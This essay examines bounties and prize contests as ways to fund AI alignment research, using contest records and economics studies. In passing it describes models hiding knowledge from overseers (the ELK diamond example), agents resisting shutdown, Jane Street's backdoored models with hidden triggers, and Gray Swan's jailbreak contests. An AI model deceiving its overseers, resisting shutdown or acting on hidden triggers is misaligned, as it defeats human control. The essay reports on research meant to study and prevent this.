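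A sponsor could also pay in stages. Kelley and Cro object that coding bounties put all the risk on contestants, because a partial solution earns nothing. Our sponsor could pay £15,000 for a solid intermediate result after three months and the other £45,000 for the full answer. The researcher would then need £6,000 in savings instead of £18,000, since the first payment would more than cover the last six months. The person with £5,000 would be only £1,000 short. The drawback is that an expert has to judge the work at each stage, and the sponsor may pay for some promising starts that lead nowhere.

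An investor could also take on the risk. The commenter imagined somebody paying a £40,000 salary in return for £45,000 of the bounty. Nine months at that salary would cost the investor £30,000, so the deal would break even if the researcher had a two-in-three chance of winning. At a 75% chance, the investor would make £3,750 on average, and the researcher would earn a wage, plus £15,000 if the work succeeded.

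To make money, though, the investor has to be good at picking researchers. The commenter asked why a funder wouldn't hire such people to make grants. One possible reply is that investors who lose their own money on bad choices would soon stop, whereas a poor grantmaker might carry on for years. But a researcher with no record would have to persuade an investor for the same reasons as a grantmaker, and it would probably be just as hard.

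### Rivals, secrecy and computing costs

A researcher's chance of winning also depends on who else is trying. Suppose each person working on the £60,000 question has a 75% chance of answering it, independently of the others, and the first to answer it gets the full bounty.

| Researchers trying | Each one's chance of winning | Each one's average pay | Chance that the sponsor gets an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
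| 1 | 75% | £45,000 | 75% |
| 2 | 47% | £28,100 | 94% |
| 3 | 33% | £19,700 | 98% |

The sponsor gains from the competition and never pays more than £60,000. The third researcher adds another nine months of work but raises the chance of an answer by only four percentage points. In practice the gain would probably be even smaller, because if one good researcher can't answer a question, the others are likely to fail too.

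Researchers often can't tell how many rivals they have. On Prime Intellect's $200 *IF-RLVR/Bench* task, one person declared an attempt on 20 May and another on 2 June, and the second posted a link to code two days later. If the first person was still working on it, at least one of them was going to waste some work, though not much on a $200 task. Anyone trying for the natural latents bounty was competing with its sponsors, who knew the problem best and were working on it for most of the time the bounty was open.

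Kelley and Cro make an exception for bug bounties because they regard two people reporting the same flaw as bad luck. Coding bounties have people work on the same thing by design, and so do research bounties.

Delaney warns that competing for prizes also discourages researchers from sharing early results, useful tools and failed approaches, so rival teams repeat one another's work. This would be a loss in a field as open as alignment. The researchers who failed to prove the natural latents conjecture still published what they had learned while the question was open, but they had only $500 to lose and might have waited if £60,000 had been at stake.

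Staged payments can also help here if researchers must publish their intermediate results to get paid, as Delaney suggests. For their second bounty, Wentworth and Lorell said they might divide the $500 among people who had posted important steps towards the solution. Such a promise works only as far as people trust the sponsor's judgement, since it's rarely obvious afterwards how much each step contributed.

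The simplest way to prevent a race is to reserve the question for one person or team. Tenstorrent, a chip company, assigns coding bounties of up to $3,000 to people who ask before starting. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists 34 code submissions to tinygrad labeled "bounty locked", so tiny corp seems to reserve bounties too. Prime Intellect has let people claim a task by submitting a first draft or a design document.

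Reserving the £60,000 question for one researcher would raise their chance of winning the bounty from 47% to 75% if they would otherwise have had one rival. But the sponsor's chance of getting an answer would fall from 94% to 75%, and the sponsor would again have to choose between people. A reservation also needs an expiry date, because nobody else could take on the question if the researcher lost interest. Prime Intellect's method seems best suited to outsiders, because they can earn a claim with a few days' work on the problem and don't need a reputation.

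Computing costs make all of these calculations worse. A researcher who used a tenth of the maximum MATS computing allowance for nine months would spend $14,400. Unlike rent, this is an expense they wouldn't have in an ordinary job. If answering the £60,000 question took £10,000 of computing, average pay at a 75% chance of winning would drop from £45,000 to £35,000, and a researcher who failed would lose £10,000 as well as going unpaid.

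A sponsor can supply the computing, and may well get it more cheaply than the researcher could. Algora's *Bounties* page lists a $1,200 task from Prime Intellect, which promises enough computing to run the training experiments once the researcher has made progress on the code. This condition protects the sponsor from paying for experiments that had no chance of working, and the researcher risks only the time and small test runs needed to make that progress.

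## What have alignment prize contests produced, and who won them?

Alignment researchers have much more experience with prize contests than with research bounties. Sponsors have run about ten contests since 2017. A contest suits a question whose answer nobody can define in advance, because the judges only have to pick the best entries. It usually pays several people. However, entrants have to guess how good their work must be to win.

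### The AI Alignment Prize

The longest-running contest, the AI Alignment Prize, asked for technical, philosophical or strategic ideas about alignment. Anyone could enter, and a blog post was enough. Early entrants could get comments and improve their work before the deadline. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev organised the contest with money from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Pleased with the first round, the three tripled the planned prize money of $5,000 (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018, *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*).

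| Round | Entries | Prizes | Total paid | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November to December 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | under $375 |
| January to March 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| April to June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| July to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The LessWrong wiki gives a total of $50,000, but the amounts it lists for the four rounds add up to $60,000, as do the amounts in the organisers' announcements.

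Most of the money went to people already in the field. The organisers gave winners' affiliations for the first two rounds, and three of the ten winners had none: John Maxwell, Alex Mennen and Alex Zhu. Together they received $5,000 of the $30,000 awarded in those rounds. Over all four rounds, Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute won or shared six of the 17 prizes, worth $28,000.

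The prize did lead to some work that would not otherwise have been done, or done as soon, though the clearest cases come from these same two people. Garrabrant's winning post from the first round, on what goes wrong when people optimise for an imperfect measure of what they want, had been an unfinished draft for months, about a fifth written. Garrabrant said it would probably not have been finished without the prize, and that finishing it led to several later posts. Kosoy thought the research agenda that won the third round would probably not have been finished without the prize either, or would at least have come out much later.

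In the second round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave the top prize to a 67-page paper by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University. A commenter saw no point in rewarding a paper that was already under way. The reply, evidently from Christiano as the funder, was that paying only for work the prize had prompted would save some money but wouldn't help create a world in which good alignment research reliably earns a living, and that every winner would have to make it look as though the prize had mattered.

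The organisers ended the contest after the fourth round because participation kept falling. Slepnev, who had suggested stopping, thought that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He thought prestige was a stronger attraction, but that it would shrink along with the number of entrants. He also didn't enjoy running a project that wasn't growing, and he had no good ideas for reviving it.

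A commenter who worked full-time on the LessWrong website then pointed out that none of the winners seemed to have a full-time commitment outside alignment. The commenter hadn't entered, expecting a winning entry to take about a month. Alexander Turner, who won prizes in the last two rounds, replied as a counterexample. Before winning the first of these prizes, Turner had been taking courses and researching molecule design, and had worked on the winning idea for five to ten hours a week over a few months. A follow-up post took about 13 hours.

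Turner's case shows that spare-time work could win. But students can usually rearrange their week more easily than people with full-time jobs, and Turner had first developed the idea for an application to a research centre, so the commenter's point still holds for most people with jobs. The discussion persuaded Slepnev that a prize for the best work was a poor way to bring in beginners, who need small, gradual rewards, and that subsidies for study and mentoring might work better. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment project prize categories* (2024) lists prizes of £50 to £200 for course projects, which are closer to the small rewards Slepnev favoured for beginners.

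### Contests on a stated problem

Later contests had narrower topics. In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for ideas on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to report honestly what it knows. For example, an AI system might be guarding a diamond when a thief steals it and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may know that the diamond is gone, but if people who judge by the video trained it to answer questions, it may answer as they would and say that the diamond is safe.

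The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already published a list of situations in which known training methods would fail. In *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), it promised $5,000 for any method that survived all of them, even if ARC could then think of a new one that would defeat it. This made entries easier to judge. A promising idea that ARC hadn't considered could earn $50,000. ARC also invited "dumb" questions and offered to comment on rough outlines, because one of its main aims was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing.

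The contest drew 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC. Most explored approaches that it had also considered, but several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. ARC said that its standards had shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest and that it had no time to correct mistakes, so failing to win a prize was weak evidence about the value of an idea.

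One small episode eases the worry that prizes make people hide their ideas. A comment under *ELK first round contest winners* (2022) describes how a researcher who had received an award for earlier work asked ARC to give a quarter of it to Scott Viteri, whose posted remark had about doubled the researcher's chance of having the idea. The request came from the researcher's generosity, though, not from the contest rules. Viteri later won $10,000 for a proposal of his own.

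The AI Alignment Awards (2023) aimed more directly at outside researchers. In *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* (2022), the organisers said their main target audience was people who had never done alignment research. They asked for proposals of up to 500 words on either goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, or how to design a system that doesn't resist being switched off. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the contest.

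The organisers of the AI Alignment Awards advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but warned that most would be far smaller. According to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards research contest* (2023), they received 118 submissions and gave seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, worth $61,000 in all. The largest went to Elliott Thornley, who proved that, under certain conditions, more useful agents will more often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown. Thornley also proposed a way to train agents to which this result doesn't apply. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a short proof that two desirable properties of such an agent can't both hold.

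The judges rewarded researchers' promise as well as their results. Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 for a proposal on goal misgeneralisation. John Wentworth, one of the judges, thought the proposal wasn't particularly promising but showed an unusually strong grasp of part of the problem. That award fits a contest meant to find people better than the $6,000 prize for a full research paper does. The paper's four named contributors, including Ethan Perez, who worked at Anthropic, had used language models to write 154 sets of test questions for other models. Perez had advised the contest, so the other three shared the money.

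Open Philanthropy ran a separate contest in 2023 for essays on when very powerful AI might arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. It drew 135 submissions, as Schukraft reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, and Open Philanthropy awarded six of them a total of $225,000. Open Philanthropy wanted essays that challenged the views behind its own grants, so the contest rewarded arguments more than research.

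### Contests for tests and benchmarks

Other sponsors have asked for something people can run. The Inverse Scaling Prize (2022) was for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, since these may be cases where training encourages unwanted behaviour. Entrants submitted a set of examples, an argument that the task mattered, and graphs showing how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that entrants in the first of the prize's two rounds got feedback from reviewers and results from other models, and could then submit an improved version in the second.

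The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize had planned to award up to $250,000, including a $100,000 grand prize, but gave only 11 third prizes of $5,000 each for more than 80 submissions. The grand prize required a robust problem of major long-term importance, and *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* (2023) explains that the organisers had found none.

When researchers tried the winning tasks on larger models, performance on many of them fell at first and then recovered as models grew. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that only four tasks still showed a steady decline under the standard test. On the rest, the largest model often did no better than the smallest, so the recovery didn't mean that models had mastered them. Still, a prize for a pattern in current models risks paying for a result that won't hold in the next generation.

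SafeBench was a competition for benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, opened it in March 2024 with its *USD250k in prizes SafeBench competition announcement* and gave entrants 11 months. The center received nearly 100 submissions and paid $50,000 each to three winners and $20,000 each to five more. Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level cybersecurity tasks, is probably the most widely used winner. Anthropic and the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes have used it to evaluate advanced models.

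Cybench has 27 authors, who would get about $1,850 each if they split the prize equally. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* describes a team of mostly students, working at two Stanford research centres under three professors. Researchers at ETH Zurich and a company, Invariant, won another first prize for a benchmark they had already presented at a leading machine learning conference, according to Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition*. Igor Ivanov, working alone, won $20,000 for a test of whether models can find and correct errors in biology protocols, but most of the winning work came from groups that had other support.

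### Contests to find faults in models

In 2025 OpenAI held a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, to find safety faults in one of its openly available gpt-oss models. Durner, who presented work from the contest, reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that it drew more than 600 submissions and that 15 teams of winners and runners-up presented their work afterwards. Researchers from leading AI companies volunteered as judges. Entrants could study the model on their own machines, which may help explain why this contest drew three times as many entries as ARC's.

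The trading firm Jane Street set a puzzle closer to interpretability, which was advertised on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. The firm had trained a hidden behaviour into each of three language models, and entrants had to find the input that triggered it. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* (2026), a paper by two entrants, describes how they received the three full models, each with 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and a much smaller one for practice. Few people could run models that large at home, so Jane Street also let entrants query them and look at their internal activity over the internet.

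Jane Street knew what it had hidden in the models, which should have made answers easy to check, but the models also had quirks that nobody had planned. One unsuccessful entrant reports in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* (2026) that the official trigger for the first model was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simple simulation played on a grid. Entrants found other odd behaviour, such as unexpected German, which the firm classed as false positives. A beginner could have spent weeks on one of these. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) posted a proposed solution to all three models. Kruger credited years in computer security for the first guess about what to look for, but that guess turned out to be wrong.

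Gray Swan, an AI security company, has probably reached the widest range of people. Contestants in its Arena compete for money by getting AI models to break their rules. When the company relaunched the Arena in October 2026, it offered $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that about 15,000 people had joined its online community, and that the best performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne.

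According to Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, the pool of people who are able and willing to compete has since shrunk. Models have become harder to fool. Companies now deploy them as agents that carry out tasks, and testing an agent takes much more technical skill than testing a chatbot. Membership of the online community hasn't fallen, but Fredrikson said it would have without a lot of work to keep people interested. The new Arena therefore has training certificates and beginners' challenges that stay open between contests. Fredrikson still thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

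### What an entry was worth

Some contests paid much better than others, but none paid the average entrant enough to live on for long.

| Contest | Entries | Paid awards | Total paid | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | about 100 | 17 | $60,000 | about $600 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 197 | 56 | $274,000 | about $1,390 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | over 80 | 11 | $55,000 | under $690 |
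| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | 12 or 13 | $66,000 or $67,000 | about $560 |
| AI Worldviews Contest | 135 | 6 | $225,000 | about $1,670 |
| SafeBench | nearly 100 | 8 | $250,000 | just over $2,500 |

(The announcement of the AI Alignment Awards counts five honourable mentions but lists six.)

At the MATS rate of $6,400 a month, even the SafeBench average would cover less than two weeks of work. That might be fair pay for a 500-word proposal, but a good benchmark can take a team months. Contest prizes mostly add to what a university, an employer or the entrant has already paid for the work. Hackathons take less time, and Good Ventures records $20,000 in prizes for six people on the winning AI safety teams at one hackathon.

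The odds of winning a prize were sometimes no better than those of getting a fellowship. About 6% of submissions to the AI Alignment Awards won a final prize, almost the same as the share of summer 2026 applicants who got an offer from MATS. ARC paid something for 28% of proposals. Losing entrants may still have learned something, and at ARC they could get comments on an outline before submitting, but no contest offered weekly supervision.

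### Why did entries to the first contest fall?

Slepnev thought the first rounds of the AI Alignment Prize had benefited from novelty, which then wore off. One participant suggested instead that perhaps 30 beginners had tried early on, seen how polished the winning entries were, and given up. This participant had felt the same way in the second round. Another had stopped thinking about the prize because it seemed to go mostly to established people for work they would have done anyway, and at least one other reader agreed.

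Part of the fall may only reflect a change in counting, but there was also a real decline. The organisers reported entries for the first two rounds but participants for the third, and some people had submitted several pieces of work to the second. For the fourth round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) allowed only one entry per person. They gave entrants five and a half months instead of two and a half, in case the deadline had been too tight, but still received only ten entries.

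Poor odds can't explain why so few people entered. The share of entries that won a prize rose from about 15% in the first round to 40% in the fourth, and the average payment per entry rose more than fivefold. Entrants couldn't have known exactly how many rivals they would have, but anyone who had seen the third-round results could have guessed there would be few.

The timing of the drop in entries fits discouragement slightly better than fading novelty. The second round drew almost as many entries as the first, though it should have drawn fewer if people had entered mainly because the prize was new. Entries fell steeply after the second set of results, in which people at universities and research institutes won $14,000 of the $15,000.

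Still, impressive winners don't always discourage other people from entering. ARC announced its first winners, including one who received $20,000, while its contest was still open. It had evaluated only 30 proposals from before 14 January, so most of the 197 proposals evidently came later. The *Inverse Scaling Prize* received 43 submissions in its first round and roughly as many new ones in its second. All three contests gave entrants feedback, but these two offered larger prizes than the AI Alignment Prize. The money or the sponsors' reputation probably explains why people kept entering.

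A list of entrants for each round could settle the question. If discouragement was the main cause, people who lost would have stayed away while new people kept entering. If novelty was the main cause, few new people would have entered the later rounds. The organisers didn't publish every entry because they wanted to draw attention only to the winners, and nobody seems to have surveyed the people who stopped entering. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons, but a reader who looked for them months later couldn't find them.

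### Who sits on the panel

The AI Alignment Awards announced four judges: Nate Soares, Richard Ngo, Lauro Langosco and John Wentworth. A commenter who knew and admired Ngo's work warned that the panel would look very odd to machine learning researchers. By the commenter's quick count, the four had one first-author paper at a top machine learning conference between them. The commenter thought it would look as if the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars but couldn't find a single senior researcher who took its ideas seriously.

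Sam Bowman, who was helping to run the Inverse Scaling Prize, agreed. Bowman expected the judging to be fair, but thought the combination of large sums, subjective criteria and a panel from a small circle would look "pretty fishy". Bowman believed the Inverse Scaling Prize had some of the same problems but reduced them with a partly numerical scoring scheme, a larger and more varied panel, and outside reviewers.

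The organisers replied that they had chosen people who had thought hard about these two problems, and that few others had. Langosco was first author of the first paper on goal misgeneralisation, and Soares was first author of a founding paper on the shutdown problem. The organisers preferred precise criteria and varied panels in principle, but thought the questions were still too vague for numerical scoring. Attracting established researchers was not their main aim. The first commenter remained unconvinced and guessed that more than 60% of their own laboratory colleagues would react badly.

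The organisers had a reasonable case for a contest aimed at newcomers, since a famous professor who had never studied the shutdown problem might judge it badly. The judges' outlook is a more important objection for outsiders. A researcher who had written several papers on the problem associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that alignment needs a scientific revolution, wondered how more modest proposals would fare, and offered to join the panel. The organisers added other judges for the first stage, but Soares, Ngo and Wentworth judged the final one. An entrant with no contacts in the field might not know that the judges had a particular outlook or how to write for it.

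SafeBench's four judges were Zico Kolter, Mark Greaves, Bo Li and Dan Hendrycks, and their criteria included how easily people could evaluate a benchmark's measurements. University groups did well in the contest, but the choice of judges may have had little effect on that, because the task favoured people with colleagues and computing resources.

### What happened to the winners

It's hard to say how many winners were outside researchers, because most announcements list only names. The clearest cases are Maxwell, Mennen and Zhu, whom the organisers of the AI Alignment Prize listed as unaffiliated. Turner, a student who was working in another field and had no research funding during term, is a borderline case.

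Two of these four won money in later alignment contests. ARC gave Maxwell $2,000 in 2022 for an existing proposal on eliciting latent knowledge. Turner won $2,500 in the third round of the AI Alignment Prize and one of two $7,500 first prizes in the fourth, for a method of discouraging AI systems from causing large side effects. Mennen and Zhu aren't among the named winners of the later contests, but most researchers never win a prize, so their absence is weak evidence that they left the field.

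Three other winners also did later work in AI safety, though it's unclear from the announcements whether they were outsiders when they won. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022) lists Sam Marks as the winner of the $20,000 prize in the first batch. He was an AI safety researcher at Anthropic by the time he gave an opening talk at the event for OpenAI's Kaggle contest. Jan Betley won an honourable mention in the AI Alignment Awards and two years later was one of nine authors of a winning SafeBench entry. Ryan Carey, a winner in the last round of the AI Alignment Prize, was still working on the shutdown problem in 2023, and mentioned a forthcoming conference paper in a comment on Akash's *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023).

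These five are a small sample, skewed toward success because people who stay in a field are the easiest to find. Any of them might have done the same work without a prize. Measuring the effect of winning would require comparing winners with people who narrowly missed, as Bol and colleagues did for Dutch grants, but the organizers of these contests haven't published the scores needed for that.

Some sponsors have tied contests to jobs more directly. Jane Street wrote in *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* that anyone who could solve an earlier puzzle had a decent chance of fitting in at the firm. In an Arena contest with the UK's AI Security Institute, Gray Swan offered the top ten contestants fast-tracked job interviews at both organisations. Most of the ten competed under pseudonyms, so a stranger could earn an interview on results alone, but outsiders can't tell who was hired.

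## What do prizes in other fields show about who wins and what gets solved?

Sponsors have published too little about alignment contests for anyone to measure their effects, so the best evidence on prizes comes from other fields. An early theoretical paper, *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983), compares patents, prizes and research contracts (which work much like grants). Patents matter little here because they pay inventors through sales, and hardly anyone sells answers to alignment questions. The choice between a prize and a contract depends on what the sponsor knows.

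### What a sponsor has to know

Gallini and Scotchmer (2002) take up Wright's argument in *Intellectual Property*. Suppose an answer is worth $50,000 to a sponsor and only one person is qualified to look for it. That person knows how much work it would take, but the sponsor doesn't. If the sponsor offers a $50,000 prize, it doesn't need to know this or judge the researcher. As long as the researcher can bear the risk of failing, they will attempt the question only when the expected reward exceeds the cost of the work, which is also when the sponsor would want them to.

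This is the clearest theoretical argument for paying strangers by result, but it assumes the sponsor knows what the answer is worth. It is also weaker when several people could do the work, because an open prize doesn't ensure that the most efficient of them takes it on. An auction would find the cheapest researcher but might not give them enough reason to work quickly. Gallini and Scotchmer conclude that the best arrangement combines fixed payments with prizes tailored to each contestant, which is close to pairing a grant with a smaller bounty.

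Useful knowledge may also be split between different people. In one of their examples, one firm could do a project cheaply but doubts that it is valuable, while another has good reason to think it valuable but couldn't do it cheaply. Neither starts, though the project is worth doing. A newcomer with free time and a senior researcher with none could easily be in this position. A published bounty on a question chosen by the senior researcher would help them, because the newcomer would learn that somebody well informed wants the answer.

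The US National Institutes of Health pays grants in advance and doesn't withhold money when a project fails, but a researcher who wastes one grant will struggle to get another. Gallini and Scotchmer therefore think such grants work much like prizes, except that applicants must first persuade the funder, and a reputation may be enough to do that. An outside researcher has no reputation to offer and may not plan to apply again, so a funder has a sensible reason to pay outsiders after they produce results. Rietzke's *Push or Pull?* (2015) makes the related point that pull funding, which pays for results, gives researchers strong reasons to put in effort that a funder can't observe.

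According to *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement* (Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot, 2011), prizes suit a sponsor who can specify a need but doesn't know which technology will meet it. The $10 million Ansari X Prize was for a craft that could carry a person 100 kilometres up twice within two weeks. Netflix paid $1 million for a 10% improvement in the accuracy of its film recommendations. A sponsor could set a similar target for the agreeable language model, but not for whether a system would ever undermine human control.

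Follow-on work may be a better reward than cash alone. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2020) studies a buyer who wants a new idea and then someone to implement it. If the buyer can't verify the effort behind the idea or see what it will cost to implement, the best scheme is mainly to favour the inventor of a valuable idea for the follow-on contract, with a cash prize as a supplement. An alignment sponsor could similarly promise a bounty winner paid work extending the result. This would suit someone who wanted a career in the field, though the sponsor would risk hiring a person who had one good idea but couldn't develop it.

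### Paying for questions further out

The form of payment can also affect how far from existing knowledge researchers choose to work. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2022) places all questions on a line, where neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers. The further a question is from anything already known, the harder its answer is to guess. An answer very close to existing knowledge adds little, while one very far away leaves a wide gap in between where people can still only guess.

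Let q be the level of uncertainty at which people stop relying on what they know and fall back on a safe option. An answer at distance d beyond the frontier is then worth

d − d²/(6q)

for distances up to 4q. The value is greatest at 3q, and Carnehl and Schneider call anything further out a moonshot.

If q is 1, a step of 3 is worth 1.5, while a moonshot of 6 is worth about 1.15 at first. But the moonshot lets the next researcher work on the midpoint of the gap, with a known answer on each side. The uncertainty there is half what it would be 3 beyond the frontier, so the same chance of success takes half as much effort. The answer also adds about 1.85, compared with 1.5 for a step of 3 beyond the frontier.

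Researchers who care only about the immediate value of their own discovery never choose a moonshot. A grant that lowers their costs moves them towards a distance of 3 but never past it. A prize can move them further if they are more likely to win it by answering harder questions. A patient funder that wants moonshots must therefore offer rewards, even if it could afford to cover every cost. A funder interested only in immediate results may do best with a mixture of grants and prizes.

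The result assumes that researchers pick their own questions, so it supports rewarding distant discoveries in general more than it supports bounties on questions named in advance. A grantmaker who could name the question could pay someone to work on a distant one. The model also assumes that researchers can always cover their living expenses. And the funder has to judge afterwards how novel and difficult a discovery was, which alignment researchers disagree about.

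Carnehl and Schneider (2024) dropped the formal comparison of grants and prizes from the final text, which *Econometrica* published in 2025. They still argue there that moonshots need forward-looking rewards, such as prizes or citations, but leave the supply of grants and awards to later research. Gans (2026), in *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge*, adds that there is no case for moonshots if research costs nothing. In the example above, two steps of 3 leave society with as much knowledge as a moonshot followed by its midpoint, and until the second discovery, the first step is worth more than the moonshot. Alignment research is costly enough that the argument for moonshots could apply, but no one has estimated whether its costs fall in the middle range where moonshots are worthwhile.

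### Solvers from other fields

InnoCentive is a website where companies post scientific problems that their own laboratories haven't solved and offer cash for solutions. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010), in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 of these problems, which had attracted more than 12,000 scientists. The further a problem was from a solver's field, the more likely they were to win. Women also did better than men, which Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute to women's position on the margins of the scientific establishment.

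This is encouraging for open competition, but most of these solvers had doctorates and were outsiders only to the problem's field. A chemist who solves a biologist's problem brings tested methods from chemistry, whereas a beginner in alignment may have none. The comparison also covers only people who submitted solutions, and people from distant fields probably submit only when they have a promising idea. The study therefore supports letting philosophers, physicists and security engineers compete on alignment questions more than it supports expecting good answers from people with no research training. The companies could also test proposed solutions in the laboratory, so a winner's background didn't matter once the solution worked.

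Amateurs have won older prizes too. *How Effective are Prizes as Incentives to Innovation?* (Davis and Davis, 2004) describes the prize that the British government offered in 1714 for measuring longitude at sea. Most interest was in methods based on the stars, but John Harrison, an amateur clockmaker, insisted that an accurate enough clock would work. The Royal Navy could test the clock on a voyage, whatever astronomers thought of the idea.

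The Wright brothers show that prizes can fail to draw out important ideas. After their first powered flight in December 1903, they refused for five years to enter contests or show their machine publicly because they feared others would copy it. Instead, they concentrated on patents and selling to the military. Glenn Curtiss won prizes with later aircraft, after getting some information from the Wrights. An alignment researcher has less to gain from patents, but could also save a good idea for a job application or a company.

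### More rivals and a fallible judge

Having more contestants gives a sponsor more chances of an exceptional entry, but it gives each contestant less reason to try hard. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) measured both effects in 9,661 contests on TopCoder, a competitive programming website. Extra rivals lowered effort, and this outweighed the benefit of more entries when it was fairly clear how to solve the problem. When it was highly uncertain which approach would work, extra rivals improved the best result.

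For example, suppose that going from five contestants to twenty makes entries 5 points worse on average. If entries differ little in quality, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the twenty will be about 3.6 points worse than the best of the five. With a standard deviation of 15 points, it will be about 5.6 points better.

Much of alignment research is uncertain in this sense, so the finding seems to favour large open contests, provided the judges notice exceptional entries. TopCoder avoided this problem because it could score programs automatically. If the disagreement between blind reviewers at the web search conference (a correlation of 0.38) was pure noise, one reviewer's score had a correlation of about 0.62 with a paper's real quality. With a judge that accurate, going from five entries to twenty improves the winner by only 1.5 points instead of 5.6. If the correlation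 fell below about 0.47, the extra contestants would make the winning entry worse.

A sponsor with weak judges may therefore do better with a small contest, or with several judges for each entry. But a small contest conflicts with the aim of letting everybody in. A sponsor can compromise by letting anyone enter a quickly judged first stage and saving the careful judging for a shortlist, as the AI Alignment Awards did. However, a hurried first stage can eliminate the strange entry that the contest was meant to find.

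### Medals, money and attention

Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, examined competitions for new farm technology that the Royal Agricultural Society of England ran between 1839 and 1939. Prizes greatly increased the number of entries and seem to have raised the quality of patents at the time. For some years the society chose the prize categories by strict rotation, and the effect on patents was especially clear in those years, which is evidence that the society wasn't just picking technologies that were already improving fast. The extra invention didn't just come from people switching away from other work.

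Medals had more effect than cash. A manufacturer could presumably use a medal to sell machines to farmers, who could see for themselves whether a machine worked. An alignment medal would be worth most to an outside researcher if it likewise helped persuade employers and grantmakers, and Slepnev's hope that prestige would attract people depends on this. A sponsor could easily copy the society's rotation by publishing a schedule of topics several years ahead, then see whether work on each topic increased when its turn came.

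*Inventing Prizes* surveys historical evidence from Britain, France and the United States, including prizes at industrial exhibitions, and concludes that these reward systems had several disadvantages in design and practice. These may be inherent in rewards that don't depend on a market. Alignment prizes face the same risk, because there are few customers who would reveal that a committee had chosen badly.

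Prizes for past work can also influence what other people study. *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2020) examined 405 scientific prizes between 1970 and 2007 and the 11,539 topics their winners were known for. It compared each topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown at the same rate over the previous ten years. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were producing 40% more papers and attracting 37% more new entrants than the comparison topics. Almost half of the new entrants were publishing for the first time. Growth was stronger when the prize was specific to one discipline, rewarded recent research or came with money.

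Research funding didn't explain the difference, at least among the 2,853 topics with grants from the National Institutes of Health. But Jin and colleagues present these results as associations rather than effects of the prizes, because a good committee might recognise a topic that is about to grow quickly. About 40% of the topics didn't outgrow their comparison group.

If even part of the association is causal, an annual prize for recent alignment work might draw many more people into the field than it pays. But the study included well-known prizes such as the Turing and Wolf, and a new alignment prize would start with little prestige. More beginners would also need more supervision, which is already scarce.

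Winning a prize doesn't seem to make scientists more innovative. *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks* (2024) compared the winners of more than 2,000 prizes with similar scientists who hadn't won. The winners were more innovative before they won, and the gap didn't grow afterwards. This is good evidence that committees can recognise innovative people who have a track record, but not that they could recognise someone without one.

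### The ARC Prize

The ARC Prize is named after the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which a program has to work out a rule from a few examples. It has no connection with the Alignment Research Center. In 2025, 1,455 teams took part, according to the organisers' technical report. Contestants submitted programs to Kaggle, which scored the programs on hidden puzzles. The best team, NVARC, scored 24.0%. The $700,000 grand prize required 85%, and ARC Prize (2025) lists it as unclaimed.

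The organisers still paid $50,000 to the five highest-scoring teams, or about $34 per team that took part. They also paid $87,500 to the writers of eight papers, or about $970 per paper submitted. There were 90 submissions, and the amount per paper is within the range of the alignment contests.

The paper prizes rewarded ideas that were more useful than their scores suggested. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won $50,000 for a very small network that reached about 8% on the same kind of puzzle, and NVARC's winning system included components based on that network. A contest that paid only for the highest score would not have rewarded her work, but people had to read the papers to choose the winners.

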